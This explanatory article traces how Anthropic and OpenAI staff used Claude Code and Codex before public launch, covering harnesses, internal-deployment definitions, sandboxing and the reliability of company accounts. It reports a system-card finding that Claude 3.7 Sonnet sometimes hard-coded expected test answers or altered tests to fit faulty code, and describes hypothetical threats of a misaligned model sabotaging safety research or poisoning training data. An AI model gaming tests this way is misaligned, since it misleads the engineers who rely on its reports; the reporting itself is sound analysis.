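# How Anthropic and OpenAI staff used Claude Code and Codex before the public could

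## What a coding agent is and what internal use means

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests, repeating these steps until a task is done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Code to the public in February 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in May 2025 with Codex, a cloud service. OpenAI had given the same name in 2021 to a different model, which turned plain language into code and was retired in 2023, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Your Robot Dev Team*. Engineers at both companies had these tools for months before most customers did, and several times since, they have also had new models to run in them before the public.

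### A failing test, from prompt to pull request

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. A test is a short program that checks whether other code behaves as intended. In the example that Anthropic's developer documentation gives for this prompt, the model first outputs a request to run the project's test command. The surrounding software runs it and returns the result, three failures. The model then outputs requests for two files, the code and its tests, and receives their contents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the remaining steps for the same kind of job, which are to edit the faulty file and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error message goes back to the model and the cycle repeats. Once the model's output contains no more requests, the loop ends and the engineer gets a closing message.

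The model itself produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex program acts on that text. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". The program executes the call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can set off hundreds of calls. Each query includes the whole history, so the prompt keeps growing toward the context window, the most text a model can handle at once. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

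According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the cloud version of Codex works in its own isolated container, typically for between 1 and 30 minutes, and commits its changes there with references to the terminal logs and test results. An engineer then reads the changes and asks for revisions or opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that people review before it joins the shared codebase. OpenAI told customers that manual review of all agent-written code remained essential. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described in its launch post how closely its own engineers reviewed the code that agents wrote for them.

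Course notes from the University of Maryland distinguish agents from earlier AI tools by the amount of work each handles at once. A chatbot returns a snippet to paste, autocomplete suggests a line or a function, and an agent works on a whole feature, bug fix or refactor (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). An agent therefore needs access to the project and permission to run commands, and most safety questions arise from that access and permission.

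### The model and the harness

The harness is everything in this loop except the model, including the tools, prompts and permission checks. UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* explain that "Claude Code names the harness; Claude Fable 5 names the model". Claude Code users can switch between Claude models with a single command. Codex is more flexible because its harness can send queries to any server that follows the same interface, according to Bolin.

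The model and the harness are not fully independent, though. OpenAI ships instructions for particular models with the Codex harness, and it trained codex-1, the model behind the 2025 launch, for software work. Codex-1 was a version of OpenAI's existing o3 model. *Your Robot Dev Team* reports that codex-1 scored 72.1 percent and o3 69.7 percent on a single try at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The gap is small, so much of what was new about Codex in May 2025 was probably in the harness, though a benchmark score is weak evidence about daily work.

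The harness also affects how much damage a mistake can do. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. Users choose how much it does without their approval. In one mode it asks before every edit and command, and in another a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code copies each file before changing it, so a user can undo an edit, but it cannot undo what a command did to a remote database or a live service. Codex runs its harness's own command tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. All of this describes the public products, and early in-house versions may not have had the same checks.

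### What counts as internal deployment

Software companies have long had their staff use a product in daily work, often before release, to find problems with it, a practice known as dogfooding. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives a recent example from OpenAI, where some staff used a beta product daily and Codex had written every line of its code.

Internal deployment is the broader term from AI policy, and its definition is disputed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The report counts prompts and other surrounding parameters as part of the system, so an unreleased harness around a public model would plausibly qualify. A system stops meeting this definition once it is released, however, and *What Should Frontier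 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the exclusivity test for that reason. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, whether or not customers also have it. These tasks are AI research, generating training data, model evaluations, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

The second approach fits coding agents better, because an agent that edits training code raises the same worries before and after launch. But that approach would leave out staff who use an unreleased model for something mundane. The broadest definition, any use of a model or tool by the developer's own staff whether or not the public has it, covers both.

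Internal use can be a stage before release or permanent. It is also older than coding agents. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public.

### Three ways to be ahead of the public

A harness and a model can each be public or not, and staff can be ahead of customers in either or in both.

Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, built the Claude Code prototype in September 2024 while getting to know the company's public API, the interface through which customers reach Claude. The prototype was therefore presumably an unreleased harness on a model that customers already had. Outsiders could test that model, but not what the harness enabled it to do. The failures to expect come from those added abilities, such as a destructive command or a faulty change that slips through review. Companies tend to disclose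 little about such cases because they write system cards, the documents that report safety tests, about models, and a new harness on an old model need not prompt one.

In its first months, Codex was an unreleased harness running on an unreleased model. Its developers told the newsletter Cerebral Valley that the earliest internal version ran on o3, which OpenAI did not release in full until April 2025. OpenAI released the cloud product together with codex-1. When the harness and the model are both unreleased, outsiders can test neither, so if the agent misbehaves, the company's staff must work out on their own whether the fault lies in the model or in the permissions. The public then learns about both on launch day, as it did in May 2025, when OpenAI published its safety results for codex-1 as an addendum to the o3 system card.

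By 2026, staff usually ran an unreleased model in a harness that was already public. Customers know the harness, and can read the source code of the Codex command-line program, but they don't know the model. Switching models takes little more than changing a setting, so a new one can spread quickly through a workforce whose tools already have access to files and terminals. Any test meant to protect the company has to come before that. Charnock and colleagues cite a 24-hour window of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before it gave staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview. A public account of staff use usually comes afterward, in the system card.

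The boundaries can blur. Anthropic launched Claude Code together with a new model, and its launch post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, leaves open which model staff had been running in the last weeks before. With that caution, the five cases are these:

| Case | Staff use ahead of the public | Harness | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at Anthropic | September 2024 to February 2025 | Unreleased | Released, at least at first |
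| Codex at OpenAI | Late 2024 to May 2025 | Unreleased | Unreleased |
| Claude Code writing its own code, and Cowork, a related Anthropic agent | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Code released, Cowork not yet | Released |
| GPT-5.3-Codex at OpenAI | Up to February 2026 | Released | Unreleased |
| Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and other new models at both companies | 2026 | Released, where known | Unreleased |

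### Why staff use before launch matters

Most companies that test a tool on their own staff risk little beyond their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI also train the models their tools run on, so an agent working in their code may be close to training pipelines, safety research and the model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Charnock and colleagues write that a misaligned or compromised model with such access could distort safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code, or poison the training data of its successor. These threats are hypothetical, and they apply more strongly to the systems of 2026 than to a prototype of 2024. Stix and colleagues wrote their April 2025 report with future systems in mind that would be more capable than any then on the market.

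Staff use may also speed up development of the next model. Anthropic told developers who joined the preview of Claude Code that they would get "the same powerful tools we use to build and improve Claude". In February 2026 OpenAI went further and described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that helped create itself, a claim repeated in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Codex is built*. Stix and colleagues describe a loop in which the company with the best internal tools improves its models fastest, pulls further ahead, and has less and less reason to release what it has. The strength of this loop is hard to judge, because an engineer who writes code faster does not necessarily produce a better model sooner, and most of the available information about the speed-up comes from the companies.

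Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts, which states that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

### How far to trust the evidence

Launch posts are the best source for dates, but their claims about staff use are advertising. Anthropic called Claude Code "indispensable for our team" and wrote that in early testing it had finished, in one pass, tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. It gave no number of users, list of tasks or failure rate. OpenAI wrote one paragraph about its own engineers, saying they mostly gave Codex repetitive jobs such as renaming things and writing tests. This claim is more modest and easier to believe. OpenAI later published a guide, *How OpenAI uses Codex*, which draws on interviews with its engineers and internal usage data, but the company chose what to show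 from both.

System cards are more careful, because their purpose is to report on safety. Pistillo collects the relevant passages. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had given staff several snapshots of the model late in training and that use broadened over time. This is good evidence that staff had early access, since a company has no obvious reason to invent it. However, the passages give no dates or head counts, and they name the model but not the harness.

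A company's risk judgement can also rest on limited evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers.

The most detailed accounts come from interviews that staff gave months after the events, among them Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast with Cherny and his colleague Cat Wu. *How Claude Code is built* (2025), an article by Gergely Orosz in his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the version for general staff use to November 2024, two months after the prototype. In a later interview, *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny recalls giving the prototype to his own team after about two days and places the meeting on a public launch in "December or November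 2024". The accounts are compatible if they concern different groups of users, but dates recalled from memory are accurate to within a month or so at best. Cherny may also be biased, since he runs the product.

Press reports often add less evidence than they appear to. Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’*, relays what Cherny reported about himself. The developer Willison (2025) had reproduced a similar statement on his blog six months earlier. Both are reliable evidence that Cherny made the claims, but neither independently confirms them.

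Public traces provide little information about the period before launch. Willison searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, for pull requests bearing each agent's mark. The earliest he found were from 21 February 2025 for Claude Code and 23 April 2025 for Codex, though he called those dates questionable. Both fall shortly before the agents' public launches, and he found nothing from the earlier months of staff use.

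Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly verify a company's report on its internal use. But they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because California now requires published safety frameworks and a false statement would stay on record. That argument is weaker for omissions than for false statements, and it doesn't apply to the first two cases, which predate the law.

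The nearest thing to outside observation is a pilot exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. The companies also supplied non-public information on how their staff used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR still depended on what the companies told it for the facts of daily use. The *Progress Report* argues that repeating such company-wide assessments at intervals would be more useful than assessing one model at a time when it goes public, as is done now.

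## Claude Code inside Anthropic, September 2024 to February 2025

Anthropic had a coding agent before Claude Code, a research project called Clide. Some engineers were already working on it when Boris Cherny joined the company in September 2024, and he first came across it in a code review. He later said on a podcast that he wrote his first pull request at Anthropic by hand, and that Adam Wolf, the colleague helping him settle in, rejected it and told him to use Clide. Clide was a heavy Python program that had to run indexing jobs and took about a minute to start.

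Cherny usually calls the origin of Claude Code an accident, but the Clide story qualifies that, because at least one colleague with a say over his code already expected an agent to have written it. That colleague, Wolf, was developing Clide himself, and Anthropic has not published how many people used it, so his expectation may have been unusual.

### A terminal program on the public API

Cherny had joined Labs, a tiny team inside Anthropic. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from spring 2026, he recalled that one colleague there built MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and two others built the desktop app. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026), a report on a talk he gave, describes the team's job as finding model abilities that could become products, and products that could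 produce signals for improving the models. Cherny believed there was a "product overhang", meaning that models could already do things no product let them do. The coding products he saw were editors and editor add-ons, in which the model mostly completed a line that the programmer had begun.

Boris Cherny wanted to learn how Anthropic's API worked, and nobody had asked him to build a terminal tool. He ran his experiments in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, so that he wouldn't have to design an interface. He told the Latent Space podcast that he used the early versions for "weird stuff", such as having them comment on the music he was listening to or explain a screenshot of his video player.

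Turning this into an agent took one small step. Anthropic's API had gained tool use, so models could now output tool calls through it. According to Stellar Moments' *Inside Claude Code* (2026), an outside summary of an interview with Cherny, his first tool was Bash, which runs commands on the computer. He copied the example from Anthropic's documentation and translated it from Python into TypeScript. Then he asked what music was playing. The model wrote a short program in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, and running it got the answer from the music player. Cherny did not know AppleScript, and he told Platformer that it would not have occurred to him to answer the question with code. He posted about the demo on the company's Slack and got two reactions.

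A program with access to Bash can search folders, edit files, run tests and reach other machines. Bash alone therefore provided most of the abilities of a coding agent, and most of the risks. Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), a write-up of an interview with Cherny and the product manager Cat Wu, describes the developers a year later still removing specialised tools and relying more on Bash.

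Cherny told Platformer that he built the prototype in a couple of days, while according to Station F, it took shape within a month of his arrival. The shorter figure probably refers to the programming itself, and the longer one to the weeks of trying out ideas around it.

### From the next desk to the whole company

Cherny recalls in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny* that the day after he first gave the prototype to his team, he found Robert, the engineer who sat across from him, already writing code with it. He protested that it was only a prototype. He told Platformer that over the following weeks its use spread outward from the people sitting around him until a lot of Anthropic was using it every day.

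Cherny gave Latent Space a more orderly account, in which the core team got access first, followed by all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. The second step is presumably the general staff release that Gergely Orosz dates to November 2024 in The Pragmatic Engineer. No published account names anyone who had to approve the release or mentions a review beforehand, although the program could run commands on employees' computers. Cherny says the tool spread because he posted about it and people told each other.

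The Claude Code team grew only after its user base did. Wu told Latent Space that the original team was Cherny and two colleagues, Sid and Ben, and that Anthropic put more people on the tool because its researchers had come to depend on it. She had been using it to build charts from data and sending Cherny a lot of feedback, and he asked for her when he was looking for a product manager. McCaffrey (2026), in *The Accidental Revolution*, an article for Foxxe Labs, gives Wu an earlier and larger role and writes that a conversation between her and Cherny "changed everything". Wu and Cherny's own account, in which she came to the project as a user, is better evidence.

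The same article dates the internal release to November 2024 and gives the two adoption figures that are now commonly cited: 20 percent of engineering on the first day and 50 percent by the fifth. Casey Newton, the journalist who writes Platformer, stated the 20 percent figure as fact in the introduction to his interview, without citing a source. He told Cherny he had read the 50 percent figure. Cherny said he had been too focused on shipping the product to step back and think about it, and neither confirmed nor corrected the number. Newton also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

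Anthropic has not published the headcount behind these percentages. The closest thing to a total is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the internal audience was "many, many hundreds of people", and he seems to have meant more than engineers. It is also unclear what counted as use, so the 20 percent may include people who opened the program once as well as people who worked in it all day.

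The first-day figure also conflicts with Cherny's recollection that much of Anthropic was using the prototype daily a few weeks after September. Either fewer people were using it then than he recalls, or the first-day figure counts some people who had already been using it before the November release. This affects the five-day figure less, because going from a fifth to a half would have required many new users.

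Cherny told Latent Space that the line on a chart of daily active users, the number of people who used the tool on a given day, was "vertical, like, for days". He also called it vertical in later interviews. Anthropic has not released the chart. His description is believable and indicates fast growth, but a line can look almost vertical even when use grows only from five people to fifty. Such a rise also cannot last long in a company of several hundred people.

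Staff paid nothing to use the tool, which gave them a reason to adopt it that customers would lack. After the launch, Wu put the average cost to users at about $6 a day, and Cherny said that a few people at Anthropic were running up thousands of dollars a day in automated jobs. Those jobs were exceptional, but they suggest that price did little to hold staff back. Staff could also take complaints straight to the developers. Anthropic's technical employees call themselves "ants" and call testing their own products "antfooding". By October 2025, according to Every, the team was getting a message in its feedback channel every five minutes. Nobody has given a comparable rate for the months before the launch.

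### What staff used it for

Stellar Moments reports that Cherny, who built Claude Code, said in February 2026 that it wrote perhaps 10 percent of his code when it launched, because the model was not good enough to do more. At first he used it to automate git, which records changes to code, to run Bash commands and to operate Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across large groups of machines. His first real coding use was unit tests, which each check one small piece of code. He chose them because the model still made many mistakes, and a bad test does less harm than a bad feature.

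In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic called Claude Code "indispensable", mainly for test-driven development (writing the tests before the code), debugging complex issues and large-scale refactoring.

The two accounts can both be true. An engineer can depend on a tool for git, shell commands and tests while writing nine-tenths of his code himself. Cherny was only one engineer, and his colleagues may have had the tool write more of their code. Some used it for other things, such as Wu's charts. The claim that it finished 45-minute tasks in a single pass is also narrow. Anthropic did not say who timed the manual work, and the claim could be true even if the tool succeeded at only one such task in ten.

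Large-scale refactoring is harder to reconcile with Cherny's view that the model was too weak for most coding. Part of the explanation may be that the launch came with a new and better model. Anthropic may have been describing what the tool could do by then, and Cherny what it had been like for most of the preceding months. The announcement was also meant to win users, while Cherny gave his figure in a talk about building products for the model that will exist in six months, an argument that is more persuasive if the tool started out weak. He was recalling the figure a year later, and "launched" could mean the internal release or the public one. Ten percent is best read as a rough recollection that the tool wrote a small minority of his code.

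It is also hard to reconcile with what he estimated much closer to the time, in the Latent Space interview recorded soon after the launch: that Claude Code had written 80 to 90 percent of its own code, with a lot of human review. That estimate covers Claude Code's codebase rather than his personal output, but he was one of the main people writing it.

### Which model they used

Cherny told Platformer that Claude Code ran on Sonnet 3.5 in this period, and the summary of his earlier interview names the same model. He does not specify whether he means the original or the upgraded version, which Anthropic labelled Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new). Customers could buy the same model through the same API, so at this stage the harness was the only part staff had before the public.

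Staff may also have had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on the same day as Claude Code, before customers did. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the model's training data included material from the public internet up to November 2024. It therefore cannot have powered the September prototype, and it was very probably not ready for the internal release in November either. The first surge of adoption almost certainly happened on a released model. If staff did use 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, they did so in roughly the last three months before the launch.

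Before 3.7 Sonnet's release, Anthropic noticed problems with the model's behaviour while evaluating it in what the company described as agentic coding environments like Claude Code. Its staff also tested six snapshots of the model, from an early one with little fine-tuning to two release candidates and the final version. Cursor, Cognition, Vercel, Replit and Canva must also have tried the new model before the public could, since Anthropic quoted their verdicts on it.

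None of this shows that Anthropic's engineers did their daily work with 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and no interview or launch document mentions it. It is a reasonable guess, because they had both a popular harness and a better model, and by the time of Claude Opus 4.6 a year later the company was openly reporting such use.

### The decision to release it

The argument for keeping Claude Code private was that if it made Anthropic's engineers faster, selling it would make competitors' engineers faster too. The record of this argument is thin and second-hand. McCaffrey quotes Cherny on the idea of keeping the tool as "our secret sauce", but no account names the people who favoured it or describes how hard they pressed. Similar reasoning persisted at Anthropic in early 2026, when Amodei said the company worried about competitors using its tools because it believed it was ahead of them.

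In late 2024, keeping Claude Code secret would have given Anthropic a short lead at most. Cherny describes Claude Code as a bare program that gives the user almost raw access to the model, which Anthropic was already selling. A rival with API access could have built something similar in weeks, and Aider, another coding agent for the terminal, already had users. A company whose advantage lay in an unreleased model would have had much more to lose from a release.

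Cherny told Latent Space that Anthropic generally puts as few people as it can on a new product, and that the team wanted signs of demand before expanding. He said the usage chart convinced the team to give the tool to outsiders. Amodei drew the same conclusion, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding was much of what Anthropic did, so its staff were at least partly representative of the customers it hoped to win. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic's staff got the tool free, knew the model unusually well and sat near the people who could fix it, but it correctly predicted demand among programmers.

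Anthropic also expected to learn from customers. When it announced Claude Code, it said the goal was to understand how developers use Claude for coding so that it could improve future models. This was a reason not to keep the tool private, because staff could supply that information only about Anthropic's own code and habits.

Cherny also gave Platformer safety as a reason. He said that early on, Anthropic was not sure it wanted to make products at all, but if it did, they had to involve coding, because that would help it build better coding models and study safety. He was explaining why the company wanted a coding product, and he did not say that anyone raised safety when discussing this release. He also did not explain what Anthropic could learn about safety from a public tool that it could not learn from internal use. One plausible answer is that outsiders use an agent in ways its makers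 would not think to test.

A launch review in late 2024, as Cherny remembers it, settled the matter. He names only himself and Amodei as participants. In his retelling, Amodei looked at the chart and asked, "Are you forcing engineers to use it?" Cherny answered that he had only posted about it. Cherny is also the source for the slightly differently worded account in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), which reports that even Amodei was surprised by the enthusiasm.

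Amodei gave his own account to Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled telling staff around the beginning of 2025 that models had become good enough for an AI company to speed up its own research with them, and that this needed a harness. He encouraged people to experiment without requiring any particular tool. The tool that caught on was, he thought, originally called Claude CLI, for command-line interface. When he saw how fast staff were adopting it, he suggested launching it externally.

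Cherny and Amodei agree that nobody forced engineers to use the tool and that its popularity inside the company led to the release, but they disagree about the order of events. In Cherny's account, the tool was already spreading by word of mouth in the autumn of 2024, which startled Amodei, the chief executive. In Amodei's account, he encouraged staff first and adoption followed. If he had already been urging staff to try such tools, it would have been odd for him to ask about forcing them.

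Cherny's dates fit the other evidence better. Orosz also dates the staff release to November 2024, and Amodei's chronology would fit the encouragement, the spread, the decision and the launch into less than eight weeks. Amodei was hesitant about details such as the name, and he may have been remembering a real appeal to staff in January 2025, when many people at the company already had the tool. Cherny does not explain the gap of two to three months between the review and the public launch. Clearing the legal and marketing questions, which Wu described as part of her job, may have taken some of that time.

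Each man emphasizes only part of what happened. Cherny chose the terminal and wrote the program, and colleagues started using it unprompted. But Labs existed to look for products, the company had already decided that any product should involve coding, and colleagues had seen from Clide what an agent could do in their own codebase.

Amodei claimed that the models could already speed up research at the start of 2025, but elsewhere in the same interview he estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent in early 2026 and perhaps 5 percent six months earlier, which he said was too little to matter. By those estimates, the gain in the first months of Claude Code was smaller still, which fits Cherny's 10 percent better than "indispensable".

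### The launch of 24 February 2025

Anthropic released Claude Code on 24 February 2025 as a "limited research preview", in an announcement mostly about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said the tool could edit files, run tests, use command-line programs and push code to GitHub. Drawing on its own usage, Anthropic planned to make tool calls more reliable, add proper support for long-running commands, and improve Claude's understanding of its own capabilities. These plans are the closest the announcement comes to describing what had gone wrong for staff.

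Anthropic's only statement to customers about human control was that the tool would keep them "in the loop at every step". It did not describe how Claude Code asked for permission or which actions needed it. Wu told Latent Space that after the launch, the team added auto-accept, a setting that lets the tool edit files and run tests without stopping, because many users had come to trust the tool and wanted to leave it working alone. The launch version therefore presumably asked for approval more often.

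Neither Cherny nor Anthropic has said what the staff version asked before it ran a command between September and February, whether it ran in a sandbox, or whether anyone kept logs of what it did. This matters because Cherny used the tool to operate Kubernetes clusters, where a mistaken command can take down a running service. He does not say which clusters he operated or what protected them. The model was too weak for scheming to be a realistic worry, but ordinary errors were a real risk, and no published account records whether any occurred.

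Anthropic's discussion of safety at the launch was about the model, 3.7 Sonnet. The announcement's section on responsible development covers the model's testing and the danger of prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a file steers a model away from its user's instructions, but does not mention Claude Code. The system card describes in detail how Anthropic decided to release the model. One internal team tested for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, another team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, chose the level of safeguards. They chose ASL-2, the second of the framework's AI Safety Levels, but warned that the next model might well need the third.

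That procedure applied to releasing a model. The account of it does not cover employees using the model in their work, and it mentions internal testers only as participants in trials that measured how much the model helped people with dangerous tasks. It also does not describe any review of Claude Code, which had begun spreading through the company with a post from Cherny.

The card's section on excessive focus on passing tests was directly relevant to the work staff had been giving the tool. In coding environments like Claude Code, evaluators saw 3.7 Sonnet occasionally write code that simply returned the answers a test expected, or change the test to match faulty code. It typically did this after several failed attempts at a general solution, especially when tests contradicted each other or edge cases proved difficult. Cherny's first real coding use of the tool had been writing unit tests,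 and Anthropic was recommending it for test-driven development. The finding came from evaluations, so it does not show how often Anthropic's own engineers had met the same behaviour in their pull requests.

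## Codex inside OpenAI, late 2024 to May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, OpenAI's staff already had their own coding agents, none of which were public. OpenAI had set a goal in November 2024 of launching one during 2025, according to *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) by Calvin French-Owen, who spent much of his last three months there on Codex. He wrote the essay after leaving in late June 2025, so it isn't launch publicity, but he isn't neutral, since he calls the launch a highlight of his career and thinks he may go back one day. Willison (2025), who linked to the essay on 15 July, said he had not seen its details of OpenAI's internal culture anywhere else.

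French-Owen describes the goal as a coding agent. Latent Space's *ChatGPT Codex* is a podcast recorded on launch day with Alexander Embiricos, Codex's product lead, and Josh Ma, who led the work on its computing platform. Its hosts instead place Codex on a roadmap towards an autonomous software engineer, a system that could do whole engineering tasks by itself. OpenAI has not published the goal, so it is unclear which wording is closer to the original.

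### Prototypes on staff computers

Although the company set the goal, French-Owen recalls three or four Codex prototypes "floating around" before OpenAI decided to push for a launch. He says a handful of people usually start such projects without asking permission, and a team forms if the project shows promise. This habit also affected the code, where he saw about half a dozen separate libraries for things like managing queues and running agent loops. By February 2025, he writes, a few internal tools were using the models "to great effect". He does not name the tools or say how many people used them.

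Embiricos told Latent Space that he had joined OpenAI from a startup that made pair-programming software, and was working on desktop software when the company shipped its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Colleagues started giving these models access to a terminal. A designer showed him a prototype, called Scientist in the machine-made transcript, that could edit its own source code. In the demo, it changed its background colour while running.

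Embiricos called this his first real "feel the AGI" moment, meaning a glimpse of AI that can do most human work, though he conceded that nobody would find the demo very impressive now. The demo shows that at least one OpenAI agent was editing its own code before April 2025, long before the company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped create itself. But changing an interface is a much smaller step than improving a model.

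He also said it was not safe to let an agent loose on a local file system, "but that's, like, where people were initially trying to use it". This is rare public evidence of how OpenAI staff first used these agents, and it is not reassuring, because employees ran experimental agents on their own machines before the developers had worked out how to contain them. Embiricos did not mention any lost files or say what limits, if any, applied.

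OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for the finished product, lists two harms Codex could cause if it ran on a user's own computer instead of in a sandbox: destroying data in any folder it could write to, and leaving the machine misconfigured. OpenAI presented these as hypothetical harms that the product's design avoided, but they were presumably real possibilities for the staff who tried the first prototypes.

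According to Embiricos, the developers learned during this period to tighten the sandbox whenever they gave the agent more freedom. They built this into the full-auto mode of what became the Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for the terminal. He said they also came to want a bigger model that could think for longer without stopping to ask for approval, and that the safest way to allow this was to give the agent its own computer.

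Around the same time they put the CLI into OpenAI's continuous integration system, which tests code changes automatically, to repair failing tests. French-Owen says these tests broke more often than one would expect, so the agent would have had many failures to repair. Unlike an agent that an engineer tries at a desk, one in a test system can start work without anyone asking it to. Embiricos called part of this work a "crazy hack". He did not say whether a person checked each repair before it went in.

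### The seven-week build

French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help launch Codex. A week later OpenAI merged two teams, in what he calls a slightly chaotic way, and the sprint began. He says Codex took seven weeks from the first lines of code to launch.

Counting back seven weeks from 16 May puts the start at about 28 March. Other recollections fit this date. Ma said on launch day that he had joined OpenAI two months earlier, just as Embiricos and others were spinning off the project. French-Owen spent his last three months at OpenAI on Codex, so he also began in late March.

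The team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people on sales and marketing, and a product manager. When they needed experienced engineers from ChatGPT to meet the launch date, they got two the next day. French-Owen remembers working until 11 or midnight most nights, and on most weekends. The team built the software that ran the containers, sped up the downloading of code repositories and trained a custom model. Embiricos said they had chosen a purely cloud-based agent partly because they expected it to be the smallest thing to ship. The night before the launch, he said, they reread their planning document and saw how much the scope had grown.

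The seven weeks covered only turning existing work into a product, so the full build took longer. French-Owen acknowledges in a footnote that the team relied on existing work, including a container service, the reinforcement learning teams and OpenAI's general infrastructure. OpenAI had announced o3, the underlying model, in December 2024. He also lists internet access among the things the team built, although customers could not turn it on until 3 June.

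No employee can have used the cloud agent for more than seven weeks before its public release, and the real period was shorter because the first weeks would have gone into getting anything to run. Staff had access to the earlier prototypes for longer.

The Codex CLI reached the public first, in April 2025. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI roles out o3, o4-Mini and Codex CLI*, OpenAI announced it alongside the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini as an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer. Embiricos said OpenAI made it open source partly because running agents safely raises problems that nobody should have to solve more than once.

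OpenAI released the cloud agent a month after the CLI, but development of the two overlapped. If the sprint began in late March, the cloud agent's first code is older than the CLI's public release, although nothing in French-Owen's essay shows that staff could already use the agent by then. The ideas did carry over from the CLI to the cloud agent, but OpenAI already regarded the cloud agent as the more important product when it released the CLI. In its launch post for the cloud agent, OpenAI predicted that handing tasks to several agents at once would become the standard way to produce good code.

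The team used Codex to build some of Codex. At 1 a.m. on launch day, the team was stuck on a broken animation and was prepared to leave it out. Embiricos said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an interview from after the launch, that an engineer pasted a description of the bug into Codex and ran the task four times. Three attempts failed and one worked, and the fix went into the release. The story favors the product, but it is believable because it includes three failures. Five members of the team then stayed until 4 a.m. to deploy the main server code and came back for the 8 a.m. livestream.

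### How the cloud agent worked at launch

OpenAI released the cloud agent on 16 May 2025 as a research preview for ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. It ran on codex-1, which OpenAI had developed from o3. Although o3 was already very good at programming contests, Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, told Sequoia Capital that professional engineers often would not have accepted o3's code. The code might work but ignore the style of the surrounding project, or come with a long description that was tiring to review.

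OpenAI made codex-1 by training o3 further on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to Embiricos, the team trained the model to follow instructions, pick up a project's style and write short descriptions of its changes, as well as to produce working code. He compared o3 to a brilliant graduate and the training to the first few years in a job.

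Wang said that building training environments for the model was one of the big challenges, because real repositories are so messy. When he and Embiricos considered using the code of Embiricos's old startup, they found that it had no unit tests, which the agent needs to check its own work. The researchers ended up generating realistic environments themselves. They also used the same container system for training and the finished product, so that customers' tasks would run under the conditions the model had learned in.

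A user began a task by typing a request in ChatGPT and choosing "Code" or "Ask". For a coding task, OpenAI started a container in its cloud and copied the user's repository into it. The user's own setup script then installed any other software the project needed. The container had internet access during this setup, but OpenAI cut the connection before codex-1 started work.

From then on, the agent could not reach anything outside the container. Each task had its own container, so several tasks could run at once without interfering. Questions asked with the "Ask" button used a simpler container that was ready sooner.

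Codex-1 searched the code with ordinary command-line tools. OpenAI had trained it to look for AGENTS.md files, in which developers write instructions for agents, such as how to run the tests. Under the model's standing instructions, which OpenAI published with the launch post, each file applied to its own folder and everything below it. When two files conflicted, codex-1 had to follow the one deeper in the folder structure, but the user's direct request overrode both. If a file listed checks, codex-1 had to run all of them after its last change, even when it had only edited documentation.

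The model's closing summary cited specific lines of files and terminal output, so a reviewer could open the log to check a claim that the tests had passed. The agent could not merge its own work into the user's shared codebase because it had no connection for doing so.

Ma told Latent Space that the system stopped any task after an hour. The longest run he had seen during development lasted two hours, when the model went "off the rails". Users could start up to 60 tasks an hour, but they could not correct the agent while it was working, so they learned that it had misunderstood a request only when they saw the result.

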